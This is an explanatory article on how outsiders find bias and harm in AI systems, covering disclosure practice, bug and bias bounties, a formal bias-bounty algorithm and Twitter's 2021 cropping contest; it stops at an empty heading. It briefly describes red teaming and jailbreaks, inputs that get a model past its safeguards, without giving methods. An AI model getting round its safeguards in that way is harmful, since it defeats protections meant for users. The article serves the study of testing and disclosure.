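# Finding Bias and Harm in AI Systems: Outside Disclosure, Red Teaming and Bounties

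## What outside testing and disclosure mean for AI

Outside testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the search for faults in an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. The developer is the company or public body that built the system and can change it. Outside finders include academics, journalists, professional hackers and ordinary users. Some find a fault by accident, some search uninvited, and some answer a developer's call for testers. Disclosure covers whom the finder then tells, in what order, and how long the public waits to hear about the fault.

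Outsiders look for bias as well as security holes. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes bias as "a systematic error in decision-making processes that results in unfair outcomes" and gives two cases. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from résumés sent mostly by men and marked down résumés containing terms associated with women. An algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud steered investigators toward young single mothers with limited Dutch, some of whom wrongly lost part of their benefits. Developers run their own tests, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical fault in a general-purpose system, especially when people use it in settings the developers never considered.

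Practices for dealing with outsiders who find flaws come mostly from software security. They suit a flaw that a second person can reproduce, that a programmer can patch, and that belongs to one company. Bias and harmful output often have none of these properties.

### What software security worked out

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has relayed reports of security holes between finders and software makers since 1988 (*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2017). In the early years, specialists mostly kept the details on closed mailing lists. Bugtraq, an open list founded in 1993, let anyone post them. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) describes the dispute that followed, though not neutrally, since Rauch had co-founded the company that ran the list. Critics argued that overworked administrators could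 not keep up and that published details helped attackers. Rauch replied that the honest reporter is often not the first to find a hole, and that exploits (working attack code) had sometimes circulated for months or years before anyone told the maker. He admitted that it is hard to say how much damage a given hole would have done had it stayed secret, which is a problem for both sides.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. It would not publish exploits, because in its experience they harm more people than they help. The deadline was meant to help finders as much as the public, because finders without an orderly route often felt they had to publish at once to force the maker to act. Coordinated disclosure is a negotiated version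 of this compromise. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines it as a process in which the finder tells the maker first and the two agree on a publication date, sometimes through a third party, whereas in "responsible" disclosure the finder sets the date alone. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists the steps as discovery, reporting, validation and ranking (together called triage), a remedy, a public notice and installation of the fix.

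Bug bounties added a financial incentive through standing offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of security vulnerabilities. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), Netscape announced a bounty for its new browser in October 1995, with a top prize of $1,000 for each severe security bug, payable only to the first person to report it. The idea spread slowly. Nine years later, Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced a $500 reward for a critical bug.

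*Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) presents the clearest case for paying, in interviews with people who ran such programs or earned money from them. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, prepared two ways of breaking into Apple's browser for a hacking contest, then learned that he could win only once. Nobody else he was willing to deal with was offering to pay, so he kept the second to himself and won with it a year later, and the hole stayed open in the meantime. Aaron Portnoy, who checked submissions for a company that bought vulnerabilities, said that each payment required installing the software, reproducing the fault, tracing its cause, and confirming that an attacker could use it before proposing a price.

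Red teaming is the third borrowed practice. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and it now covers any deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to learn where it does. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe the AI version as organizations commissioning outside experts to attack their systems before release. They add that a good team needs people from varied professions and regions, with varied political outlooks. A conventional security team can manage with less variety because its members will agree on what counts as a break-in, whatever their backgrounds.

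All of this depends on Portnoy's routine working. If the fault does not reappear on the checker's machine, nobody gets paid. If no patch is possible, the agreed date serves no purpose, and if no single company owns the fault, the finder does not know whom to tell. Netscape's first-finder rule also works only if the judges can tell when two people have found the same fault.

### Flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability

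The security term "vulnerability" is too narrow for AI. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) point to two occasions when lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The filings harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court, even though no attacker had exploited anything. They also help illustrate four terms that Longpre and colleagues distinguish.

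| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviors of an AI system that allow a breach of a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred | The chatbot's tendency to invent court cases |
| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The filing of a brief that cites invented cases |
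| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the safety engineer's word | Lawyers relying on the chatbot without checking its citations |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the security professional's word, for something that an attacker could exploit | A gap in the safeguards that lets through a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent |

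Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". That gives a judge something to check a report against, such as a developer's promise that images will be "free of demographic bias", one of their sample statements. But the definition also protects developers that publish sparse descriptions, because finders then have little to measure the model against. Longpre and colleagues address this by counting implicit policies too, though somebody must then decide what the implicit policy was.

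### Why one bad answer proves little

Users and developers both expect a machine-learning system to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it let one unwanted message through is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed messages may change little, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. At the other extreme, developers will not tolerate some outputs even once. Most reports fall in between. McGregor and colleagues describe a 2024 public event where hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed one instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. A single failure may point to a wider problem, or it may only reflect the prompts the tester happened to try.

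Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question harmfully in 1% of tries, and each try is independent. The chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 tries and about 95% for 300.

So a finder who tries 20 times will probably conclude that nothing is wrong. If a finder does report the problem and the developer's staff repeat the prompt 20 times, they will fail to reproduce it 82% of the time, and under normal software triage they would then close the report. If users ask the question a million times a day, they will get about 10,000 harmful answers.

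Chance can also make a problem look more common than it is. A finder who sees one harmful answer in 20 tries might report a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 25%. Checking a repair takes even more tries. After 300 tries with no harmful answers, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is now below about 1%. Distinguishing a fall from 1% to 0.5% from chance takes about 4,700 tries on each version, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change.

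Bias can be harder to spot than a harmful answer, which a reader can recognize on sight. Suppose a career-advice chatbot advises 60% of men with a job offer to ask for more money, but only 50% of women. Either recommendation is sensible, and no single conversation contains an error. To find the bias, someone has to write many pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's group and count the answers. A structured test like this, against a stated standard such as equal treatment, is called an audit. Twenty pairs are too few to show much. If the answers vary independently, the count will show no gap, or a gap in women's favor, nearly a third of the time. With 400 pairs, the chatbot would be expected to recommend asking for more money to 240 men and 200 women, and a standard test would detect the difference about four times in five.

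The names in those 400 pairs also have to differ only in the sex they suggest. A first name may also suggest age or class, so a gap between two names may not be a gap between men and women. A finder who tries ten topics and reports only the one with a gap makes the evidence of bias look stronger than it is. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias may itself be biased, and that outside observers may be unable to tell. The developer has the full record and could often determine whether a report is sound, but it could also dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check.

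### Judgment, repair and ownership

Counting can establish a difference, but competent people disagree about whether the difference is unfair or the output harmful. The judges of the OLMo reports found that harm sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, and that some material, such as certain depictions of religious figures, is taboo or illegal in one culture and celebrated in another. A developer's aims can also conflict. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a system is supposed to treat political groups alike and also enforce a policy that one group breaks far more often than another, so it cannot both apply the rule evenly and produce equal outcomes.

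AI flaws are also harder to repair. A programmer cannot stop the career adviser from treating women differently by rewriting a faulty line of code, because no single line causes it. According to Cattell and colleagues, the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. Because most developers run their models on their own servers, users cannot easily see which version they are using, and after a change the person who found a problem can no longer demonstrate it.

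The case for keeping quiet until a fix is ready is weaker for biased advice than for a security hole. Secrecy about a security hole protects users as long as attackers don't know about it, but biased advice does harm without an attacker until it is fixed, and the people it affects could rely on it less if they knew. The developer still has a fair claim to some time to check the report, since a false accusation of bias also does harm. But the argument that publication helps attackers, which was so influential in the Bugtraq years, mostly doesn't apply unless the report also shows how to misuse the system.

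It can be hard to know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI system. CERT/CC faced this problem when it published a notice that crafted inputs can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training a model through many small corrections. CERT/CC asked whom it was supposed to coordinate with. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that wouldn't fix systems already in use, and nobody had a list of the affected products. Language models present the same problem, since one flaw can appear in several companies' models at once. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to notify each company separately. Shared reporting systems are meant to remove that burden.

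### The design levers of a bounty program

A bias bounty extends the bug bounty to this harder material by paying outsiders to show that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. In January 2022 researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from AI, published the fullest study of whether this can work. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, by Kenway, François and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who run security bounties and sets out the choices that any bias bounty has to make. Kucenko and colleagues reproduce these "design levers" in full.

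| Lever | Options |
|---|---|
| Target's consent | Voluntary (reports only about organizations that have agreed to receive them) or adversarial (reports about others too) |
| Pay | Non-monetary rewards; a bounty per finding, generally with nothing for a repeat; a temporary contract, with a fee whatever the tester finds; or salaried employment |
| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure (finders may publish after a set time without further approval), coordinated disclosure, or non-disclosure |
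| Participation | Public, or private and by invitation |
| Management | By a bounty platform, by the organization itself, or by a mixture of the two |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited |
| Scope (the flaws and systems about which the program accepts reports) | Anywhere from constrained to expansive |
| Access | Anywhere from closed box (public product only) to open box (extra access, for example to source code or documentation) |

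The levers describe information security programs, as Francois and Costanza-Chock (2022) said when presenting the work, and some of the usual settings fit bias poorly. Paying nothing for a repeat report makes sense when it adds no information about a bug, but a second finder's independent sample adds evidence about a statistical flaw. Ellis and Stevens's *Bounty Everything* describes bounty hunting as piecework. Under that arrangement, someone who carefully tests 400 pairs and finds no gap earns nothing, even though the result is useful to anyone who relies on the system.

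The developer's consent may matter most, because a voluntary program works only if the developer wants to know about problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* gives reasons to doubt that many do: security helps sell a product, and the law requires companies to disclose data breaches, but the people whom biased systems hurt are often not the paying customers. Some participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) went further and thought that organizations may prefer not to learn of vulnerabilities in their AI. Using a bounty platform does not remove the problem. Kenway and colleagues found that platforms tend to favor the organizations that pay them, which typically have the right to keep findings private.

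The kind of access a company gives also affects who can take part. A wide public call can reach the people whom a biased system affects, but open-box material such as source code is most useful to people who can already program, and Kenway and colleagues caution against building a community of testers that shuts out everyone else. When Twitter paid outsiders in 2021 to look for bias in its image-cropping tool, it chose public participation, open-box access and a strict time limit. A time limit suits a company that is still learning to handle such reports, but it doesn't help a user who notices a problem the month after the program ends. A permanent program helps that user only if the company has staff with the skill to assess the report and the authority to change the system.

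## Formal models of rewards for finding bias

Running a permanent bias bounty requires judging each report and repairing the system. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) presents a design in which software does both. This is possible because the paper uses a narrow definition of bias, under which a system is biased against a group if it makes more mistakes about that group than it has to.

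### A claim that software can check

The framework applies to models whose predictions have a recorded right answer, such as whether a person in a census file has a job. The finder submits two programs instead of a written report. The first is a function *g* that takes a person's record and returns 1 if the person belongs to a particular group and 0 if not. The second is a model *h* that makes predictions for members of that group. If *h* makes fewer mistakes on the group than the current model *f*, *g* and *h* together form a "certificate of sub-optimality". Its strength depends on μ, the group's share of the population, and Δ, the fall in the error rate within the group.

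Each half of the pair prevents a different problem. If finders sent only a list of failures, the organizer could not tell a real pattern from cherry-picked examples, which was the OLMo judges' main complaint. The organizer can use *g* to look for the same pattern in fresh data. Without *h*, finders could collect money for pointing to a group on which nobody can do better, such as blurry photographs.

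The repaired model uses *h* for everyone in the group and *f* for everyone else, which lowers the overall error rate by μ × Δ. Suppose a system makes 250 mistakes on 1,000 people, and 60 of those mistakes fall on a group of 200, an error rate of 30%. The submitted model makes 40 mistakes on the same 200 people, or 20%. The group's share of the population, μ, is 0.2, and the drop in its error rate, Δ, is 0.1, so the overall error rate falls by 2 percentage points, from 25% to 23%.

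If every accepted pair lowers overall error by at least ε, the process must end, because error cannot fall below zero. A starting error of ℓ₀ allows at most ℓ₀/ε updates. For example, with a starting error of 25% and an ε of 2 percentage points, there can be at most 12 updates.

At the end, either the model is close to "Bayes optimal", meaning that no model could predict better from the same information about each person, or a better model exists that none of the participants can find. A Bayes optimal model has the lowest achievable error on every group at once, which is why improving predictions for one group need not worsen them for another. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two outcomes has occurred, so when a small or uniform crowd of finders reports nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is good.

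### Reusing the held-out data

The organizer cannot measure μ and Δ on the whole population, so it estimates them on held-out data, records that the finders never see. If the organizer keeps reusing the same records, a finder who submits thousands of slight variations and learns how close each one came can end up fitting the quirks of those records instead of finding a real improvement.

Globus-Harris and colleagues guard against this by giving away very little. Their checker accepts a pair if the estimated improvement μ × Δ is at least three quarters of ε, and it answers only "accepted" or "rejected". It also shuts down after about 2/ε acceptances. So few acceptances allow only a limited number of possible answer sequences, and the answers therefore reveal little about the held-out records. The proof requires

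n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

held-out records, where U is the largest number of submissions allowed and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rejected pair would have improved the model by less than ε, and every accepted pair really improves it by at least ε/2. Because an accepted pair may deliver only half of ε, the limit on updates doubles, to 25 in the example.

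The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so even a large increase in submissions adds fairly little to it. But the requirement is very large to begin with. For an ε of 0.02 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 86 million records for 1,000 submissions and about 142 million for a million submissions. These amounts are enough for the proof to hold, but a real program may need far fewer records. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a more complicated checker, which adds random noise, would reduce the requirement by a factor of √(1/ε), or about seven here.

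*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) later improved on this for a related problem. Its algorithm needs an amount of data that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can beat that rate in general. When ε is 0.02, that is 50 times less data, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the algorithm searches a family of groups and models specified in advance and does not check arbitrary submissions from the public, so an open bounty cannot simply adopt it.

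### Protecting earlier gains

Groups overlap, so an update that improves predictions for one group can worsen them for another. Suppose one finder improves the predictions for women and another later improves them for people over 60. The second update might make predictions worse for older women and undo part of the first gain. After each update, the software therefore tests every earlier version of the model on every group that has already received an update. If an earlier version does clearly better on women, the software goes back to using that version for women. These repairs go through the same checker and count toward the same limit on updates.

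The guarantee is loose, especially for small groups. A group's error can rise by up to ε/μ above the lowest level it had reached, where μ is the group's share of the population. For the group of 200 in 1,000, with an ε of 0.02, that allows a rise of 10 points, enough to undo the whole improvement from 30% to 20%. For a group that makes up 2% of the population or less, it allows a rise of at least 100 points, so there is no guarantee at all. A smaller ε tightens the guarantee, but halving ε requires eight times as much data.

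The algorithm also doesn't protect groups that no finder has reported yet. When Globus-Harris and colleagues ran it on income data from Oregon, the updates for young and middle-aged people clearly raised the error for a group combining Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, for whom they had not yet submitted a model. The order of submissions also affected which ones the checker accepted, so a finder's income in a paid program would depend partly on who submitted first. On employment data from New York, the checker accepted separate models for men and women in one order and rejected both in another, although final error rates were mostly similar.

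### Paying for improvement

Suppose the organizer pays $1,000 for each percentage point cut from the overall error rate. The finder in the example earns $2,000. The total cannot exceed $25,000, however many people take part, because there are only 25 points to remove.

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, had already used this property in a betting market for prediction models. Each participant's profit is the model's error before their change minus its error after. The intermediate errors cancel in the sum, so the total profit is the first model's error minus the last model's. They contrasted this with the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in film recommendations and nothing for 9.9%. Participants in their market also had to put down a deposit, which they could lose if their change made the model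 worse. A deposit discourages careless submissions but keeps out people who cannot afford it. Abernethy and Frongillo suggested vouchers as a partial remedy.

Rewards based on overall improvement are a bad deal for anyone who looks for harm to small groups. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, one finder lowers the error rate for a group of 200 by 10 percentage points, and another lowers the rate for a group of 10 from 60% to 10%. Each member of the smaller group gains five times as much, but overall error falls by only half a point, so the second finder earns $500 while the first earns $2,000. This is fair in one sense, since both receive $100 for each mistake they remove, but the second finder had far fewer records to learn from and may well have worked harder.

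In practice the second finder would earn nothing. At an ε of 0.02, the checker rejects any improvement it estimates at less than 1.5 percentage points, so a group that makes up less than 1.5% of the held-out records can never qualify, even if its error rate falls from 100% to zero. Kucenko and colleagues report a similar objection to the scoring rubric in Twitter's contest, which gave more points for harms that affected more people and so discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people.

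Paying for Δ alone would not solve this. A finder could split the group of 200 into ten groups of 20, submit each one separately and collect ten times as much, whereas paying by μ × Δ gives the same total however the finder splits the group. A better option is to count each record from a small group several times when measuring overall error. The limit on payouts would still hold, because the proof works for any weighting that the organizer fixes in advance. But the organizer would have to name the groups that deserve extra weight, and much of the appeal of a bounty is that outsiders can find groups nobody had thought of.

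Money also cannot make up for missing data. Okoroafor's general algorithm guarantees a given accuracy within every group above a minimum size, but reducing that minimum to a tenth requires 100 times as many records. The same reduction requires only ten times as many if the groups can be listed and each person belongs to a limited number of them.

### Two trials with students

In spring 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a much simplified version of the framework with 83 students, in 36 teams, in a University of Pennsylvania class on ethical algorithm design. Each team worked on its own copy of a model and saw the held-out error after every submission, so the trial did not test the guard against overfitting or whether teams could build on each other's work. Nearly all of the most successful teams combined their own ideas about promising groups with automated search, and they did better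 than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

One of the best teams had 15 pairs accepted and cut overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Most of that improvement came from its first two pairs, whose groups were men and women. Those groups together make up the whole dataset, so the two updates in effect just replaced a weak model with a stronger one, bringing the error down to 17.0%. The other 13 pairs removed 0.3 points between them. The last pair covered 0.09% of the records and cut the error inside that group from 56% to 32%. If pay were based on overall improvement, it would have earned less than 1/250 as much as the first pair.

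*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial from 2023, with 139 students in 45 teams. This time the teams competed to improve one shared model, which predicted the incomes of people in the southern United States and was already fairly accurate. They earned points in proportion to the error they removed. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs in just over a month. One team submitted 3,137 of them by automating its search, which accidentally blocked the queue for everyone else. The checker accepted only 20 updates to the shared model, from 11 teams, and one team made the first seven. The final shared model beat the best model built by any single team, but only by about 0.01%.

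The organizers concluded that they should limit the number of submissions per day. They would also raise the reward over time, because early teams took the easy improvements. They do not discuss that a rising reward gives finders a reason to withhold a discovery, as Charlie Miller did with his second browser exploit. Neither trial provides much evidence about monetary rewards. The students in 2023 received no cash, and their grades depended mainly on separate team models.

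When the students defined a group by sex, they picked women 96% of the time, and many explained in their write-ups that discrimination might have affected the pay of the groups they chose. They were looking for injustice, but the checker could reward them only for finding inaccurate predictions. A model that correctly predicts low pay for women has made no mistake, even if their pay is low because employers underpay them.

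### Bias that is not a prediction error

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge two limits that come from the data. If the members of a group in the dataset are unrepresentative, the model can look accurate for that group and still fail in use. And if the developer never recorded the information that matters most for a group, there may be no better model to submit, so the finder earns nothing. Fixing either problem takes new data, and the organizer would have no held-out records to test a fix. They suggest that the developer collect better data about a group when its error stays high despite many finders. This is sensible, but the pay rule gives nobody a reason to report a failed search.

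The framework also assumes that the recorded answers are correct. Suppose the task is to predict whom a company would have hired, and the company used to favor men. A model that copies the old preference then counts as more accurate than a fairer one. Even when the right answer is undisputed, someone has to record it honestly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that paying people for accurate work stops motivating effort as AI improves, and it proposes audits that keep some human effort worthwhile at a finite cost. This matters here because workers who label data can hand in an AI's answers instead of their own. If the held-out labels come from a model with the same bias as the one under test, the checker will not detect that bias.

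Many harms occur without any error. The career adviser that treats men and women differently makes no mistakes, so there is no error rate to reduce. The organizer cannot easily fix this by redefining error, because the framework adds up mistakes one record at a time, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups. An insulting stereotype in a chatbot's answer is also hard to count as an error, because there is no single correct answer to score it against.

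The framework aims for the best achievable accuracy on each group, not for equal error rates across groups. It would leave one group with 30% errors and another with 10% if nobody could improve on either. Globus-Harris and colleagues defend this by pointing out that any model with equal error rates would do no better for any group and might do worse for some. This argument is strong when only the number of mistakes matters, but weaker when a developer could choose not to use the model on the group it serves badly.

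The person who notices a harm often cannot train a model that removes it. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose an interface where users would mark bad predictions and software would try to build *g* and *h* for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) suggests paying for the information in some cases even when no fix is ready, because an accurate description of a system's faults is valuable to the people who use it. This seems the better rule for bias, although it would again require a person to judge the reports.

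### What a report is worth

The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists six issues that organizers of any bias or safety bounty must settle: how to set pay for problems of different scale and severity, evaluate submissions, disclose findings in good time, give users a workable way to report, get fixes deployed, and avoid perverse incentives. The algorithm deals with evaluation and repair, for a narrow class of bias. Its pay reflects scale but not severity. A wrong prediction that costs someone a welfare payment counts the same as one with no consequences, unless the organizer builds the difference into the definition of error. The report mentions one perverse incentive, a badly specified bounty that draws people into the wrong kind of work. The student trials suggest others, such as incentives to flood the checker and to race for the easy improvements.

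Economists have modeled the price of security reports in more detail. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) works out the bounties that maximize a software company's profit. For severe bugs, which attackers are also looking for, the best bounty rises with the chance that such bugs remain in the product. For minor bugs that attackers ignore, it is half the company's expected loss from users discovering the bug. If there is a 50% chance that users will discover a minor bug, and discovery would cost the company $10,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the company should offer $2,500.

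Biased advice resembles the second case because it does harm without an attacker. But the formula includes only the company's losses. If the same fault costs job applicants $1 million in lost pay and the company expects to lose only $5,000, the profitable bounty is still $2,500. A company that follows this rule will underpay for bias whenever the people harmed are not its customers and cannot make it pay. In the model, public credit can also replace part of the cash, which would make a bounty cheaper to run but would not correct the underpayment.

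The best available data on whether higher pay brings better reports come from security. Google roughly tripled its top reward in July 2024, from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the reports before and after the increase. Bugs in reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while there was no significant change in two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same. The total number of bugs rose by about 37%, but the tests for a causal effect on the total were inconclusive. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed. The gains came from experienced researchers who turned to more valuable bugs and from a small group of very productive new researchers. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who come across bugs while using a product respond little to larger rewards. If the same is true of bias,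 larger rewards will attract more specialists but not many more of the people whom the system treats badly.

AI has since made reports easy to generate, but checking them still takes time. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, extended the model of Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang to cover rules against spam, such as deposits, submission limits and compulsory demonstrations. These rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their main calibration, stricter rules shrink the pool of expert searchers from about 26 to 9. The company then misses more of the severe bugs but has fewer reports to check, so it benefits only if checking is costly enough. A company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the stricter rules in this calibration, because it can shrink the pool by paying less. The model's numbers have no real-world units,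 so they cannot be used to determine whether stricter rules would benefit a particular company.

With bias, strict rules probably appeal to the company even more, and for a bad reason: it still saves on checking, but much of the harm from a missed problem falls on other people. A more promising response is to pay for better evidence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that security programs will increasingly reward reports that are ready for review rather than mere AI-generated suspicions. The pair of *g* and *h* is an extreme example, since it comes with its own test and repair. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a set of paired prompts that the developer could rerun, along with counts of the answers.

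Someone who tests carefully and finds nothing still earns nothing. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models a bounty in which searchers spend resources looking without knowing whether any bug exists, and the organizer adds bugs of its own. The organizer of a bias bounty could similarly plant a known bias in a test copy of the system. Searchers would then have something to find even if the original system had no bias, and the organizer would learn how thoroughly they had searched. If nobody reported the planted bias, the absence of other reports would be only weak evidence that the original was unbiased. However, the planted bias would have to be about as hard to find as a real one, or people would collect the reward for it and stop looking.

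## Contests that paid outsiders to find bias

The contests that organizations have held look little like the formal bounty algorithm. Twitter held the first in 2021. Entrants described harms in their own words, and four judges argued over which mattered most. Twitter also let outsiders test a tool it had built and still partly used, which hardly any later organizer has done.

### Twitter's cropping tool

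From January 2018, Twitter cropped photo previews using a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. Developers train such models on recordings of eye movements, often from college students, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. In September 2020 a PhD student named Colin Madland, who is white, tweeted that the tool favored his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests that weekend. In one that AlgorithmWatch describes, the tool repeatedly cropped Barack Obama out of an image that also showed a white politician.

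Twitter's machine-learning ethics team investigated for four months and confirmed the users' complaint that the tool tended to favor white people over Black people. It also tended to favor women over men. In May 2021, eight months after the complaints, Twitter published the study and began showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped on its phone timeline. Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, thought the study was decent but narrow. It had reduced race to Black and white, and there could be other problems that nobody had looked for.

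Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, wanted outsiders to look for harms in Twitter's cropping model. She had thought of a bias contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and now had about four weeks to organize one for the 2021 meeting. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with an account at HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to enter between July 30 and August 6. Entrants got the model and the cropping code. They had to report a harm that went beyond Twitter's own study, grade their own entry, and supply the code and data needed to reproduce the result. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, with $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalizable entry.

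The team had eight entries on the last evening and about 32 by the next morning. It then had less than 48 hours to grade them. Three of the four judges came from outside Twitter, and the fourth was the company's head of security.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss technical university EPFL, built a program that altered pictures of faces to make the model rate them as more eye-catching. The faces that scored highest were younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The runner-up, a company called HALT AI, showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs, and also studied photographs of people with disabilities. The third-place entry showed that the tool favored English over Arabic script in memes. The other two prizes went to a demonstration that the model favored emojis with lighter skin and to a way of stopping the tool from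 cropping an image. One entry that won no prize reported that the tool selected the last panel of a comic strip, which gave away the ending.

Kendra Clarke of the ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding all these biases would have taken the team a year. As an organizer, she may have been generous to the contest, but the team had needed four months to study race and gender alone. Accounts differ on how many biases the contest found. *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a figure of roughly 100 from an analyst at the research firm Forrester. With 32 entries, that would be an average of about three per entry.

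### Working an entry through the rubric

People disagree about what counts as harm, so Yee's team wrote a points system, which Kucenko and colleagues describe. Entrants first classified a harm as unintentional if it arises with ordinary images, or intentional if someone has doctored the image. Unintentional harms earned more points. Each type of harm also had base points, with more for denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation than for damage to someone's reputation, mind or finances. Multipliers raised the score for factors such as severity, the number of users affected and the clarity of the evidence.

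Anita Lilla Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, published her entry, *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, with its self-assessment. She tested whether the tool favored wealth, using photographs of household objects and rooms from homes around the world, each labeled with the family's income. For each of 31 topics, such as "floor" or "toothbrush", she placed photographs from the poorest quarter beside ones from the richest and recorded which of each pair the model chose. It tended to choose rich families' small objects but poor families' floors, walls and ceilings. Verő guessed that shine, logos and clutter attract the model.

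| Part of the score | Grade | Verő's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 20 points | Crops dwell on cluttered rooms or expensive objects |
| Erasure | 15 points | Richer people's version of life may dominate |
| Underrepresentation | 20 points | Poorer people's objects appear too little, their clutter too much |
| Reputation | 8 points | The crops misrepresent poorer people's homes |
| Damage | 1.2 | The harm is measurable along one axis, income |
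| Users affected | 1.3 | It could affect everyone |
| Likelihood | 1.3 | It probably happens every day |
| Justification | 1.0 | The findings are promising but preliminary |
| Clarity | 1.5 | Anyone can rerun the code |

The base points total 63. Verő added the multipliers to get 6.3, for a score of 63 × 6.3 = 396.9, plus an unspecified amount for creativity. The entry did not win a prize.

The extra points for harms that affect many people discourage work on small groups, and the Algorithmic Justice League criticized them. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once often suffer the worst harms, but also praised the extra credit for harms that cross more than one group. By Verő's arithmetic, the penalty for studying a small group is modest. If the multiplier for users affected had been 1.0 instead of 1.3, the score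 would have dropped by less than 5%, to 378. Claiming one more harm worth 20 points would have raised the score by 126.

Entrants gained most by listing as many types of harm as they could. Verő measured only which photographs the model rated higher, and counted this as four harms without measuring any of them in users. Kenway and colleagues asked for clearer definitions and for reasons behind the weights. They also regretted that Twitter never published the winners' scores, so nobody can check whether the judges applied the rubric as Verő did. The organizers themselves didn't fully trust the rubric, and at the last moment they added "honorable mentions" for entries that scored too low to win but seemed important.

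### What Twitter did next

In its account of the contest, Twitter promised to use the rubric when assessing the risks of its own models. It also said that it was still moving away from automatic cropping, but the contest did not cause that change, which had begun months earlier. The organizers traced much of the bias to the eye-tracking data, which is public, so other developers who had trained models on it could learn from the results.

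In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Chowdhury said that companies usually hear only the loudest complaints about bias, and that the bounty had helped Twitter build a way to collect and use feedback from other people. She hoped to make the bounty permanent, but Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

### Bias Buccaneers and the Department of Defense

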